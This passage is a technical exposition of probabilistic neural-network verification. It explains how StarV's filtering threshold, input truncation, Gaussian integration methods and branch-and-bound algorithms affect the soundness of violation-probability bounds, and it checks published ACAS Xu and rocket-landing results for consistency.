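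But filtering requires the algorithm to compute many more probabilities. Besides those of the violating parts of the finished pieces, which it needs even without a threshold, it must compute the probability of each intermediate set it tests, and each of these is an integral over a polyhedron. Tran and colleagues warn that this filtering may require a lot of computation.

The threshold applies to a whole piece, not just its violating part. In the filtered run on the same ACAS Xu network, 2,662 of the surviving output sets reach the unsafe region, but their violating parts have a total probability of 3.88 × 10⁻⁶, which is less than the threshold for a single piece.

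### Why the discarded mass belongs in the upper bound

Let Q₀ be the input set, with probability m₀, and let R₁, …, R_r be the sets that the algorithm has dropped. As in the exact algorithm, the surviving and dropped sets together cover Q₀ and overlap only in sets of probability zero, because dropping a set only moves it from the surviving list to the dropped list.

Filtering does not alter the surviving stars, so the algorithm can still compute L, the total probability of their violating parts. The dropped sets may contain further violations, so

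P(V ∩ Q₀) = L + Σ P(V ∩ R_i).

Each term in the sum lies between 0 and P(R_i). Adding up these limits gives

L ≤ P(V ∩ Q₀) ≤ L + D, where D = Σ P(R_i).

The upper bound is U = L + D, so the interval [L, U] has width D. If the input set contains all the probability, this interval is sound for the violation probability p.

In the running example with p_f = 0.05, the algorithm drops the left piece, x ≤ −2, which has probability 0.0228. The violations above 1.5 remain, so L = 0.0668. Adding the dropped probability gives U = 0.0668 + 0.0228 = 0.0896. This interval contains the true value, 0.0730. With p_f = 0.01, the algorithm drops nothing and returns 0.0730.

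L alone is a valid lower bound, but reporting it as the violation probability is unsound. Any error makes the network look safer than it is, because filtering can drop violations but cannot add them. Suppose a violation in the running example required both y > 0.5 and x < 0, which corresponds to g = max(0.5 − y, x). Only inputs below −2.5, which have probability 0.0062, would violate the property. A filter with p_f = 0.05 would drop all of them, giving L = 0. A tool that reported only L would then call the network safe even though it has counterexamples. The sound interval is [0, 0.0228].

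The verifier can also compute the upper bound U from the inputs it has proved safe, without a record of the dropped sets. If S is the total probability of the safe parts of the surviving pieces, then L + S + D = m₀, so U = m₀ − S.

### How small the threshold has to be

Setting p_f = 0 guarantees exactness, since no probability is below zero and the algorithm drops nothing, but a small enough positive threshold also works. A ReLU network has finitely many pieces, so the algorithm tests finitely many sets. Let m be the smallest positive probability among them. If p_f ≤ m, the algorithm can drop only sets of probability zero. Everything later splits would have made from these sets also has probability zero, so D = 0 and L = U. In the running example, m is 0.0228, so any threshold up to that value gives the exact answer.

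The user does not know m in advance, but can recognize an exact result afterwards because D is zero. L can also equal p when D is positive, if all the dropped pieces are safe, but the verifier would have to examine those pieces to detect this.

A small threshold does not guarantee a narrow interval, because p_f limits the probability of each dropped piece, not their total. For example, 10,000 dropped pieces with probabilities just under a threshold of 0.00001 have a total probability of almost 0.1. Dropping r pieces gives D < r·p_f, and r can be as large as the number of finished pieces. For the network with 376,352 output sets, this bound guarantees a width below 0.01 only if p_f is at most about 2.7 × 10⁻⁸.

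A verifier can keep the interval no wider than a user's chosen ε by tracking the total mass it has discarded. It drops a set only if the new total would still be at most ε, and processes it otherwise. This rule guarantees the width but not the running time, since the verifier may use up ε long before it finishes the analysis.

Lowering p_f towards zero over repeated runs also gives a convergent method. D becomes zero once p_f is no greater than m, so the method becomes exact after finitely many runs. If the verifier stores each dropped star and the layer it had reached, it can continue from there instead of starting again.

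### Inputs outside the truncated set

StarV's input sets leave out the tails of the Gaussian, and the same accounting covers them. The inputs outside Q₀ act like a piece that the algorithm dropped before the first layer. Their probability is 1 − m₀, and any share of them may violate the property, so

L ≤ p ≤ L + D + (1 − m₀).

If the running example restricts x to [−3, 3] and uses no filtering, the inputs left out have probability 0.0027, and the interval for the full distribution is [0.0703, 0.0730]. Its upper end equals p because every omitted input happens to be a violation.

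Filtering and truncation can be combined. With x in [−3, 3] and p_f = 0.05, the left piece runs from −3 to −2 and has probability 0.0214. The algorithm drops it and finds L = 0.0655, so the upper bound is 0.0655 + 0.0214 + 0.0027 = 0.0896. Truncation lowers L but leaves the upper bound unchanged, because the verifier proves the same inputs safe in both cases, those from −2 to 1.5.

For an input known to be in Q₀, the violation probability is P(V ∩ Q₀)/m₀, which is 0.0705 in the example. With filtering, the interval for this conditional probability is [L/m₀, (L + D)/m₀]. Without filtering, the conditional probability lies between L and L + (1 − m₀), because dividing L by m₀ raises it by (L/m₀)(1 − m₀), which is at most 1 − m₀. The conditional probability can still differ from p by as much as 1 − m₀.

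StarV's main lower and upper bounds are L and L + D. They bound the probability that an input lies in the set and violates the property, rather than the conditional probability, because Tran's formula for a ProbStar's probability does not divide by m₀. StarV also computes a separate range for the untruncated Gaussian, from L to L + D + (1 − m₀).

Tran and colleagues write that StarV estimates the violation probability under truncated Gaussian inputs, which can mislead readers. A truncated Gaussian is normally rescaled so that its total probability is 1, and the violation probability would then be conditional on the input lying in the set. On ACAS Xu network 1-7 with property 3, every input in the set violates the property, so the conditional probability is 1. StarV instead reports 0.986574, which is the probability of the input set itself.

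Goubault and Putot (2024), in *A Zonotopic Dempster-Shafer Approach to the Quantitative Verification of Neural Networks*, report the interval [1, 1] for this query. Their method divides the input set into boxes, assigns each a probability and propagates them through the network. Those probabilities add up to 1, so their result and StarV's measure different quantities.

The probability an engineer needs depends on why the input set has limits. If a sensor can't produce values outside the range, the conditional probability is appropriate. If the Gaussian is the real model and the limits are there only to make the computation possible, the upper bound should include the omitted probability. The ACAS Xu experiments are closer to the first case. Goubault and Putot explain that each Gaussian is centred on the benchmark's range for that input, with a standard deviation chosen so that the range ends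 three standard deviations from the mean.

The omitted probability grows with the number of inputs. Cutting each of n independent Gaussian inputs at three standard deviations leaves out a probability of 1 − 0.9973ⁿ, which is 0.0134 for five inputs and about 0.24 for a hundred. Cutting at four standard deviations leaves out about 0.0003 for five inputs, but the larger set may contain more pieces.

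### Published results with and without a threshold

Tran and colleagues ran StarV on ACAS Xu with p_f = 0 and with p_f = 0.00001. The table lists the main bounds, which exclude inputs outside the set.

| Property and network | p_f | Output sets | Reported bounds | Time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 2, network 1-6 | 0 | 376,352 | 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ | 1,287 |
| Property 2, network 1-6 | 0.00001 | 4,874 | [3.88 × 10⁻⁶, 0.0538] | 228 |
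| Property 3, network 1-7 | 0 | 500 | 0.986574 | 7.5 |
| Property 3, network 1-7 | 0.00001 | 190 | [0.984972, 0.985307] | 6.6 |
| Property 4, network 1-9 | 0 | 471 | 0.989244 | 7.2 |
| Property 4, network 1-9 | 0.00001 | 142 | [0.989244, 0.989244] | 5.4 |

On network 1-6, filtering reduced the number of output sets by a factor of 77 but the time only by a factor of 5.6. The filtered run therefore took about 14 times as long per output set, since it also processed and tested the sets it later dropped. The upper bound rose from 9.07 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.0538, so nearly all of the discarded mass was safe. Each dropped set had a probability below 0.00001, so the algorithm must have dropped at least 5,383 sets.

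Whether the filtered result is good enough depends on the threshold to be proved. For network 1-6, the upper bound on the violation probability is 0.0673, including inputs outside the set. This proves that the probability is at most 0.1, in less than a fifth of the time of the exact run, but not that it is at most 0.01. The exact run can't prove the 0.01 threshold for the full Gaussian either, since truncation alone raises its upper bound to 0.0134.

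Results from 2023 for an earlier version of the method, which Goubault and Putot reproduce, follow the same pattern on nine networks with property 2. A threshold of 0.00001 made the analysis 3 to 12 times faster and gave intervals 0.033 to 0.107 wide. The most useful interval was [0.0305, 0.0726] for network 3-1, where the unfiltered value was 0.0445. On network 1-7 with property 3, which has few pieces, the run took 4.7 seconds with filtering and 3.6 without.

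The 2023 experiments also covered two networks that control a landing rocket. Each has nine inputs and five hidden layers of 20 ReLUs, and the properties require the network to use the thrusters to stop the rocket from tilting further. Li and colleagues later tested ProbStar on the same networks with p_f = 0.001. The last column gives the resulting widths.

| Property and network | Result at p_f = 0 | Time (s) | Interval at p_f = 0.00001 | Time (s) | Width at p_f = 0.001 |
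|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Property 1, network 0 | 7.98 × 10⁻⁸ | 5,904 | [4.15 × 10⁻⁹, 0.0675] | 1,159 | 0.715 |
| Property 2, network 0 | 0 | 13,133 | [0, 0.1053] | 2,216 | 0.832 |
| Property 1, network 1 | 8.68 × 10⁻⁸ | 5,164 | [0, 0.0536] | 1,230 | 0.554 |
| Property 2, network 1 | 0 | 1,496 | [0, 0.0162] | 449 | 0.357 |

Network 1 shows why L can't be used in place of the violation probability. With p_f = 0.00001, L is zero for both properties. The unfiltered analysis finds violations of property 1 but none of property 2, so a user who saw only L could not tell them apart. At p_f = 0.001, the intervals are so wide that they give little information about safety, although part of their width may come from inputs outside the truncated set.

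Li and colleagues' figures for ProbStar on ACAS Xu clearly include those inputs. They bound the probability of safe behaviour, and subtracting the bounds for network 3-1 from 1 gives [0.0305, 0.0861] for unsafe behaviour. The lower end matches the 2023 result, and the upper end is 0.0134 higher, which is the probability outside the input set. The bounds for the other networks follow the same pattern, except that the lower bound for network 1-6 is 0.002808 and the 2023 figure is 2.8 × 10⁻⁶. The factor of 1,000 suggests a copying error.

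The same comparison shows that a per-region threshold also has this weakness in a box-based method. In their experiments, Li and colleagues stopped refining once no undecided box had a probability above 0.00001, but on network 1-6 the undecided boxes still had a total probability of 0.0153.

### Whether the published bounds include all the discarded mass

StarV's upper bounds include some discarded mass, since they exceed the lower bounds when p_f is positive. We can check whether they include all of it by using the networks on which every input violates the property. S is zero on these networks, so L + D must equal m₀ at any threshold.

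Network 1-9 passes this check to six decimals, but network 1-7 fails it. Its input set has probability 0.986574, while the filtered upper bound is 0.985307, which leaves 0.0013 of the probability unaccounted for. The published interval therefore does not contain the value it should bound.

The gap may arise because the program did not record every set it dropped. The filtered run has 310 fewer output sets than the unfiltered one, and if each had a probability just under 0.00001, together they would total almost 0.0031, more than enough to explain the gap. Errors in the estimated probabilities of the 190 surviving sets could also explain it, if they averaged about 7 × 10⁻⁶ per set.

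The 2023 results make the second explanation plausible. For network 1-7, the unfiltered value was 0.976871, which is 0.0097 below the probability of the input set even though the algorithm had dropped nothing. The filtered interval was [0.9801, 0.9804], which is above the unfiltered value. Filtering can't raise L, so at least one of these probabilities must be wrong. For network 1-9, the filtered interval of [0.9796, 0.98] also excludes the unfiltered value, which was 0.989244.

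For property 2, all nine filtered intervals from 2023 contain the corresponding unfiltered value, as does the later StarV interval for network 1-6. This is weaker evidence, because the intervals are wide enough to contain the right value even if some discarded mass was not counted. If a tool also reported S, users could check every query by confirming that L + S + D equals m₀.

The results Tran presents for adaptive cruise control raise a similar doubt. The analysis computes the probability that, at some point in the first T time steps, the distance to the car ahead becomes unsafe and stays unsafe for the next five. The interval is [0.01902, 0.01907] for T = 20 and [0.0121, 0.0125] for T = 30. Any run that meets the condition within 20 steps also meets it within 30, so the probability can't fall as T grows. If both results start from the same distribution, at least one of the intervals is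 wrong. Such a drop could come from errors in computing the probabilities of the individual sets or, if the analysis used filtering, from unrecorded discarded mass.

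## Computing the probability of each piece

An exact list of pieces gives an exact violation probability only if the verifier can compute the probability of each violating part exactly. In the running example, the violating parts are intervals, and the error function gives their probabilities. With two or more inputs, they are usually polytopes (sets with flat faces), and there is no formula for the probability of most polytopes under a Gaussian. Verifiers then rely on numerical integration, which introduces errors into the computed violation probability.

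### Boxes and correlated inputs

Boxes are the easy case. If the inputs x₁, …, x_n are independent Gaussians with means μ_i and standard deviations σ_i, then

P(a_i ≤ x_i ≤ b_i for every i) = ∏ ½ [erf((b_i − μ_i)/(σ_i√2)) − erf((a_i − μ_i)/(σ_i√2))].

The factors multiply because the inputs are independent. For other independent continuous inputs, each factor becomes F_i(b_i) − F_i(a_i), where the cumulative distribution function F_i(x) is the probability that input i is at most x.

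If the inputs are correlated, with covariance matrix Σ, the verifier can find a matrix A such that AAᵀ = Σ and write x = μ + Au, where the coordinates of u are independent standard normal variables. This puts an affine layer in front of the network. The original first layer can absorb it, since W(μ + Au) + b = (WA)u + (Wμ + b), so no ReLUs are added. If the property refers to x directly, the verifier substitutes μ + Au there too. The method also works if Σ is not invertible. In that case A needs fewer columns than there are inputs, and u still has positive variance in every direction, as the exact algorithm's proof requires.

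The box formula now applies to boxes in u, which are slanted in the original coordinates, so Li and colleagues align their regions with the covariance matrix. Suppose x₁ and x₂ are standard normal with correlation 0.6, so that x₁ = u₁ and x₂ = 0.6u₁ + 0.8u₂. The quadrant where x₁ and x₂ are both positive is a box in the original coordinates but a wedge with an angle of 126.9 degrees in the new ones. Its probability is 126.9/360 = 0.352, whereas multiplying the two separate probabilities would give 0.25. Dividing the angle by 360 works only because the wedge's corner is at the mean and the density of u is the same in every direction.

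### Why polytopes are harder

A single linear constraint is also easy. The value h·x is Gaussian with mean h·μ and variance hᵀΣh, so

P(h·x ≤ r) = Φ((r − h·μ)/√(hᵀΣh)),

where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Several constraints at once are a different matter. Wang and Tsiotras bound the probability of each subproblem by an expression of the form P(MX + q ≤ 0), with one row of M for each constraint. They note that this is easy to compute for a Gaussian X, because MX + q is Gaussian too. But the probability that all its coordinates are negative at once is a multidimensional integral, and it has no general closed form.

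A triangle is enough to show the difficulty. Let u₁ and u₂ be independent standard normal variables, and let T be the set where u₁ ≥ 0, u₂ ≥ 0 and u₁ + 2u₂ ≤ 2. For a fixed u₁, the other variable runs from 0 to 1 − u₁/2, so

P(T) = ∫₀² φ(u₁) [Φ(1 − u₁/2) − ½] du₁ ≈ 0.1109,

where φ is the standard normal density. The upper limit for u₂ depends on u₁, so the double integral doesn't separate into a product as it would for a box. One integral remains, and the error function alone can't solve it. With n inputs, up to n − 1 nested integrals can remain.

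Under a uniform distribution, the density is constant and a probability is a ratio of volumes. The triangle T has area 1, so if the input is uniform on the square from 0 to 2 in each direction, T has probability exactly 1/4. In higher dimensions a program can cut a polytope into simplices, the generalization of triangles and tetrahedra. A simplex with corners v₀, …, v_n has volume

|det(v₁ − v₀, …, v_n − v₀)| / n!.

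If the network's weights and the limits on the inputs are fractions, the corners are fractions too, so exact arithmetic gives the probability without error. However, the amount of computation becomes very large as the number of inputs grows. In the running example, x is uniform on [−3, 3] and the violating intervals have a total length of 2 out of 6, so p is exactly 1/3.

### The Genz and Botev methods

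The simplest numerical method draws random inputs and counts how many land in the polytope. It fails when the polytope is very improbable, since one with probability 10⁻¹⁰ receives one hit in ten billion draws on average. Alan Genz and Zdravko Botev developed methods that instead choose each point's coordinates one at a time, within the limits the constraints allow, and weight the point to correct for this restriction.

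For the triangle T, Genz's method works as follows.

1. The constraints allow u₁ to lie between 0 and 2, which has probability 0.4772.
2. Take a number w between 0 and 1 and set u₁ = Φ⁻¹(0.5 + 0.4772w). For w = 0.5, this gives u₁ = 0.639.
3. With this u₁, the constraints allow u₂ to lie between 0 and 0.680, which has probability 0.2519.
4. Multiply the two probabilities to get the weight, 0.4772 × 0.2519 = 0.1202.

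The average weight over all w from 0 to 1 is exactly P(T). With more variables, the method first changes coordinates so that the first constraint involves only the first variable, the second constraint only the first two, and so on. It then averages the weight over a cube with one dimension fewer than the number of variables.

Genz's method estimates the average by evaluating the weight at points spread evenly through the cube. It repeats this with several random shifts of the whole point set and uses the spread of the results to estimate the absolute error at a stated confidence level. The error estimate is statistical, so the true error can be larger.

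The pieces of a network usually have more constraints than variables. On ACAS Xu, the input box already bounds each of the five inputs from both sides, and every split adds another constraint. The covariance matrix of the constrained quantities is then not invertible, so a routine that requires an invertible matrix can't handle them directly. It has to collect all the constraints on each variable and use the tightest ones.

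In Genz's method, a few points can carry most of the total weight when the polytope lies far from the mean, which makes the estimate unreliable. Botev's minimax tilting method shifts the distribution from which it draws each coordinate and adjusts the weights to compensate. It chooses the shifts that minimize the largest possible weight. It then averages the weights of random points and estimates the relative error (the error as a fraction of the probability).

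Botev's method also gives a guaranteed upper bound. The probability is the average weight, so it can't exceed the largest weight, which the method already computes when choosing the shifts. Even without shifts, the largest weight for T is 0.4772 × 0.3413 = 0.1629, at u₁ = 0, so P(T) is at most 0.1629.

StarV appears to use Botev's method, since Tran defines the probability of a ProbStar as Botev does, using a standard normal density subject to lb ≤ Cz ≤ ub. The error estimate is statistical with either method.

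The difference between absolute and relative error matters when a result is a sum of many small probabilities. StarV's unfiltered result for ACAS Xu property 2 on network 1-6 is 9.07 × 10⁻⁶, summed over 80,621 unsafe output sets. If the estimates were all off in the same direction by up to 10⁻⁹ each, the total error could reach 8 × 10⁻⁵, about nine times the result. Independent random errors of that size would largely cancel, leaving a total error of around 3 × 10⁻⁷. If each estimate were within 1% of the correct value, the total would also be within 1%.

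### From an estimate to a sound interval

A verifier that lists all the pieces correctly but estimates their probabilities is exact only if we assume the integration routine makes no error. Published results give reason to doubt this assumption. For the same query on network 1-6, Goubault and Putot list an unfiltered result of 1.87 × 10⁻⁵ from the 2023 version of the ProbStar tool, about twice the later StarV figure. Neither run dropped any pieces, so integration is the most likely cause of the discrepancy unless the input distributions differed.

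Giving each piece a confidence interval doesn't solve the problem. If StarV computed a 99% confidence interval for each of the 80,621 sets, about 800 intervals would miss the true probability on average. The chance of any miss is at most the sum of the intervals' failure probabilities, so keeping that sum below one in a thousand would limit each interval's failure probability to about 10⁻⁸. With normally distributed errors, each interval would have to extend about 5.7 standard errors either side of the estimate, compared with 2.6 for 99% confidence. Even then, the result would be only probably sound.

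Guaranteed bounds would restore soundness. Suppose the verifier has proved that the violating part of piece j has a probability between l_j and u_j. If the algorithm has dropped nothing, then

Σ l_j ≤ P(V ∩ Q₀) ≤ Σ u_j,

where Q₀ is the input set. To bound p itself, the verifier must add the probability outside Q₀ to the upper bound.

The verifier can compute both ends of this interval using only upper bounds for the individual sets. It adds the upper bounds for the violating parts to get U. To get L, it adds the upper bounds for the safe parts and subtracts the total from the probability of Q₀, which the box formula gives if Q₀ is a box. The guaranteed bounds from Botev's method could therefore give a sound interval without statistical estimates, although it might be wide.

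Boxes give another guaranteed bound. We cut the triangle T into four strips, each 0.5 wide in u₁. In each strip, one box fits inside the triangle and a taller one covers the triangle's part of the strip. The inner box in the last strip has zero height. The probabilities of the inner boxes add up to 0.0901 and those of the outer boxes to 0.1283, so P(T) lies between these values. With 1,000 strips, the interval would be about 0.00015 wide. Its width tends to zero as the number of strips grows, so the method is convergent.

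It is also possible to bound the density instead of the set. The density of two independent standard normal variables is e^(−s)/(2π), where s = (u₁² + u₂²)/2. For every s ≥ 0,

1 − s + s²/2 − s³/6 ≤ e^(−s) ≤ 1 − s + s²/2.

Both bounds are polynomials, which a program can integrate over a polytope by formula. For T, they give [0.1090, 0.1172], and adding terms narrows the interval. The bounds work best near the mean, because for large s they are very loose unless the polynomials have many terms.

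### Events that overlap

Adding the probabilities of the pieces works because the pieces don't overlap, but properties that extend over time can involve overlapping sets. ProbStar temporal logic, which StarV uses for systems such as a car controlled by a network, has operators for "always" and "eventually" within a fixed number of steps. "Eventually unsafe" is the union of the events "unsafe at step 0", "unsafe at step 1" and so on, which can overlap because the car can be unsafe at more than one step.

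Tran and colleagues convert a formula in this logic into a list of alternatives S₁, …, S_n. Each alternative is a set of linear constraints on α, and the formula holds if at least one alternative holds. StarV's exact algorithm computes the probability of the union of these alternatives, while its approximate algorithm estimates only lower and upper bounds on that probability. Tran and colleagues express the exact probability using inclusion–exclusion.

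For example, suppose a system is unsafe at the first step if α₁ > 1 and at the second if α₂ > 1, where α₁ and α₂ are independent standard normal variables. Each event has probability 0.1587, and both happen with probability 0.0252. Subtracting this overlap from the sum of the two probabilities gives 0.2921, the probability that the system is unsafe at some step.

In Tran's cruise-control example, the unsafe period must last at least six steps and can start at any step from 0 to T. Each starting step gives one alternative, so a single sequence of reachable sets has T + 1 alternatives. Inclusion–exclusion then has 2,047 terms for T = 10 and about 2.1 billion for T = 30, but many of them cancel. For example, if the distance is unsafe during steps 0–5 and steps 2–7, it must also be unsafe during steps 1–6, so adding the alternative that starts at step 1 to this intersection doesn't change it.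 The terms with and without that alternative have opposite signs, so an algorithm that recognizes this can skip both.

Tran also gives an easily computed lower bound, the largest probability of any single set, which holds because the union contains each set. This bound can be far too low. With ten independent steps, each unsafe with probability 0.1587, the system is unsafe at some step with probability 0.822, but the bound is still 0.1587. Adding the ten probabilities gives a valid upper bound, but here the sum is 1.587, which provides no information. Stopping inclusion–exclusion early gives better bounds. The sum up to and including the pairs is always a lower bound, here 0.454, and the sum up to and including the triples is always an upper bound, here 0.933. Computing both bounds takes 175 terms, instead of the 1,023 in the full sum.

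The complement is sometimes much simpler. If "unsafe" is a single linear inequality at each step, "never unsafe" requires all the opposite inequalities to hold, so it describes one polytope. For the ten independent steps, the probability of at least one unsafe step is therefore 1 − 0.8413¹⁰ = 0.822. The cruise-control property doesn't simplify this way, because avoiding a run of six unsafe steps requires only one safe step in every six consecutive steps, and there are many ways to choose those safe steps.

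### Distributions known only in part

If the analyst knows the input distribution only in part, let p_min and p_max be the smallest and largest values of p over all distributions that fit this knowledge. If the input in the running example has variance 1 and a mean between 0 and 0.5, p rises from 0.0730 to 0.1600 as the mean increases.

Goubault and Putot describe such partial knowledge with a *p-box*, a pair of functions that bound the cumulative distribution function from below and above. In this example, the bounds are the cumulative distribution functions of the Gaussians with means 0 and 0.5. The p-box also allows non-Gaussian distributions between these bounds, so the range for p widens slightly to [0.0682, 0.1649].

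To compute with a p-box, Goubault and Putot divide it into slices of probability. Each slice becomes an interval with a weight, meaning that this much probability lies somewhere in the interval. The intervals may overlap, because a weight is not the probability of the whole interval. For any set S,

Σ w(t), over the intervals t inside S ≤ P(S) ≤ Σ w(t), over the intervals t that meet S.

Cutting the p-box in the running example into ten slices of weight 0.1 gives the interval [0, 0.3]. With 100 slices, the interval is [0.06, 0.17]. As the slices become finer, the interval approaches [0.0682, 0.1649] rather than a single number.

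For a network, the method must also propagate the weighted sets through the layers. Goubault and Putot compare two ways to do this on a small network with hidden neurons ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and ReLU(x₁ + x₂). The event is that one output, the sum of the two neurons, is at least 2. With x₁ uniform on [−2, 2] and x₂ uniform on [−1, 1], this happens exactly when x₁ is at least 1, so the true probability is 0.25.

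| Slices per input | Bounds with intervals | Bounds with zonotopes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | [0, 1] | [0, 0.5] |
| 10 | [0, 0.7] | [0.2, 0.3] |
| 100 | [0.05, 0.52] | [0.25, 0.26] |
| 1,000 | [0.062, 0.502] | [0.25, 0.251] |

The interval version's bounds stay wide however fine the slices are, because it treats the neurons separately, as interval arithmetic does. A zonotope keeps track of the inputs they share. The zonotope version currently requires independent inputs. The interval version can also handle unknown dependence by using the Fréchet inequalities, such as P(A and B) ≤ min(P(A), P(B)), but the resulting bounds are looser. For the same event with Gaussian inputs, the upper bound is 0.2 if the inputs are independent and 0.59 if their dependence is unknown.

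Goubault and Putot say that their method, unlike ProbStar, accepts arbitrary distributions and gives fully guaranteed bounds. On ACAS Xu property 2, they divided the five-dimensional input set into 600,000 boxes and analysed each network in under a minute. All nine unfiltered ProbStar results from 2023 lie inside their intervals, but this is only a weak check on ProbStar's integration because the intervals are wide. For network 1-6, the interval [0, 0.020] contains both of the conflicting unfiltered results.

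Fazlyab and colleagues assume even less, only that the mean and covariance are known. Without the Gaussian assumption, they have to prove that the network is safe on a much larger ellipsoid, which is much harder. With five inputs and a safety probability of 99% to prove, the squared radius, measured relative to the covariance, rises from 15.1 for a Gaussian to 500 with Chebyshev's inequality. This makes the ellipsoid almost six times as long in every direction.

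For this proof, Fazlyab and colleagues replace each ReLU with input z and output y by the conditions y ≥ z, y ≥ 0 and y² = zy. They add inequalities that link pairs of neurons, then use adjustable multipliers to combine all the conditions into one matrix inequality. A semidefinite program, a type of convex optimization problem, searches for multipliers that satisfy it. If it finds them, they prove the safety bound. If it doesn't, the network may still be safe, because the combined inequality also allows outputs the network can't produce.

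In the running example, the ellipsoid method uses only the mean of 0 and variance of 1 to prove p ≤ 0.444, but the best possible bound is 0.3125. The function (x + 0.5)²/4 is never negative and is at least 1 on the whole violation set, so p cannot exceed the function's expected value, (1 + 0.25)/4 = 0.3125. A distribution with probability 0.28125 at 1.5, 0.6875 at −0.5 and 0.03125 at −2.5 has the required mean and variance. Moving the outer points slightly outwards, with a small adjustment to keep the mean and variance, brings p as close to 0.3125 as desired. An input that is 1 or −1 with equal probability never violates the property, so p can range from 0 to 0.3125.

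The definitions of soundness and completeness therefore have to change. An interval is sound if it contains p for every distribution that fits the available knowledge. An exact method returns p_min and p_max (or the limits that p can approach), and a convergent method approaches them, so the width of its interval tends to p_max − p_min instead of zero. A wide interval could therefore reflect either loose bounds or a lack of knowledge about the input. To tell these apart, the analyst can look for distributions that bring p close to each end of the interval, as in the example above.

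A verifier needs a third possible answer besides yes and no. If the mean can be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, the condition "p is at most 0.1" holds for some of the permitted distributions and fails for others. A decision-complete verifier should report this, since no further computation can settle the condition without more information about the input.

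## Branch and bound: intervals that converge to the true probability

Some verifiers work only with boxes, because boxes are the regions whose probabilities are easiest to compute. These verifiers use a strategy called branch and bound. They divide the input space into boxes, use bound propagation to prove boxes wholly safe or wholly violating, and split the undecided ones. The strategy doesn't need the network's linear pieces, so it also works for smooth activation functions such as tanh. However, boxes rarely fit the boundary of the violation set exactly, so the method usually narrows an interval around p without returning p.

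In *Solving Probabilistic Verification Problems of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2025) prove that their algorithm PV (ProbabilisticVerification) is sound, and that it is complete under certain conditions. The soundness proof is short. In the January 2025 preprint, one of the completeness conditions is too weak and another is stronger than necessary.

### The algorithm

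PV bounds each probability separately. It starts with the whole input space as a single undecided box and [0, 1] as the interval for the probability. It then repeats five steps.

1. Select the N undecided boxes with the highest probability, where N is a batch size chosen by the user.
2. Compute a lower and an upper bound on g over each selected box, using a method such as CROWN.
3. If the lower bound is at least 0, add the box's probability to the safe total S. If the upper bound is below 0, add it to the violating total L.
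4. Report the interval [L, 1 − S].
5. Cut each selected box that is still undecided in two, along one input, and put the halves back on the list.

Selecting the most probable boxes makes sense because deciding them would narrow the interval the most. Batching lets a processor bound many boxes at once.

PV cuts an input's range at its midpoint if the range is bounded, and at zero if it is unbounded on both sides. It cuts a range from a to infinity at 2a or 1, whichever is larger, and mirrors this rule for ranges that extend to minus infinity. The cuts on an unbounded input therefore fall at 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the probability beyond the last cut tends to zero. A categorical variable such as gender usually enters the network as several 0-or-1 inputs, one per category. A cut along one of them puts people in that category in one box and everyone else in another.

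PV needs a formula for the probability of any box. Besides independent inputs, this allows mixtures of simple distributions, and Bayesian networks, which build a joint distribution out of conditional probabilities. If the permitted inputs form a polytope Q, Boetius and colleagues enclose it in a box and use

P(violation | x in Q) = P(violation and x in Q) / P(x in Q).

PV can bound the numerator and the denominator separately, since membership in Q is another set of linear inequalities. The analyst should first check that the denominator is positive.

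In the running example, the rules for unbounded ranges lead to cuts at −4, −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2. Interval arithmetic proves that the boxes below −4 and above 2 are violating and that the three boxes between −2 and 1 are safe. The boxes [−4, −2] and [1, 2] stay undecided, so the interval is [0.0228, 0.1814]. The table shows the next two rounds with a batch size of two.

| Round | Box | Bounds on g | Label | Probability |
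|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−4, −3] | [−1.5, −0.5] | violating | 0.0013 |
| 1 | [−3, −2] | [−0.5, 0.5] | undecided | 0.0214 |
| 1 | [1, 1.5] | [0, 0.5] | safe | 0.0918 |
| 1 | [1.5, 2] | [−0.5, 0] | undecided | 0.0441 |
| 2 | [−3, −2.5] | [−0.5, 0] | undecided | 0.0049 |
| 2 | [−2.5, −2] | [0, 0.5] | safe | 0.0165 |
| 2 | [1.5, 1.75] | [−0.25, 0] | undecided | 0.0267 |
| 2 | [1.75, 2] | [−0.5, −0.25] | violating | 0.0173 |

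The interval is [0.0241, 0.0896] after round 1 and [0.0414, 0.0730] after round 2. The upper bound now equals p, because the cuts happened to land on −2.5 and 1.5, so the boxes labelled safe contain every safe input. The lower bound will keep rising towards p but never reach it, because the box that begins at 1.5 is always undecided.

### Soundness at every step

Three statements hold throughout the run:

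- Every box in the violating total lies inside V.
- Every box in the safe total lies outside V.
- Any two boxes overlap only in a set of probability zero.

At the start, both totals are empty and there is only one box, so all three statements are true. The algorithm adds a box to a total only when the bounds prove the sign of g on the whole box, so if the bounds are valid, the box goes into the correct total. When the algorithm cuts a continuous input, the two halves overlap only at the cut, which has probability zero. All three statements therefore remain true after every step.

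So L is the probability of a subset of V, and S is the probability of a subset of the complement of V. The basic inequality then gives L ≤ p ≤ 1 − S. L and S never decrease, so each interval lies inside the previous one.

The proof doesn't depend on how the algorithm selects boxes or where it cuts them. A poor choice can waste time or even stop the interval from narrowing, but the interval will still contain the true probability.

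### What completeness requires

The completeness theorem in the preprint rests on five conditions.

- **Bounds.** As a box shrinks to a point, the gap between the lower and upper bounds on g tends to zero, and the gap is zero for a single point.
- **Selection.** The algorithm eventually selects every undecided box that has positive probability.
- **Splitting.** The cuts do not neglect any input.
- **Boundary.** The set where g = 0 has probability zero.
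- **No tie.** If the condition on probabilities is f(p₁, …, p_v) ≥ 0, then f is not exactly zero at the true probabilities.

The conditions on bounds, selection, splitting and the boundary are meant to make the intervals converge. Excluding ties as well makes PV decision-complete.

Interval arithmetic meets the condition on bounds. If a layer's inputs have ranges of widths w, its affine part produces ranges of widths |W|w, where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights, and a ReLU never widens a range. The width of the output range is therefore at most a constant times the width of the box, and in the running example the constant is 2. Boetius and colleagues prove that CROWN also meets the condition.

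Selecting the most probable boxes satisfies the selection condition. A box B could remain unselected forever only if infinitely many boxes at least as probable as B appeared. Because each box has only two halves, there would then be an endless sequence of such boxes, each cut from the one before. The boxes in this sequence would shrink to a set of probability zero, so they can't all be at least as probable as B. (Discrete inputs with finitely many values allow only finitely many cuts.) Only finitely many boxes can therefore come before B, and the algorithm selects each of them once, so it eventually selects B.

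### Why the interval closes

A short proof of convergence uses continuity of measure, the fact that if each set in a sequence contains the next, their probabilities tend to the probability of their intersection.

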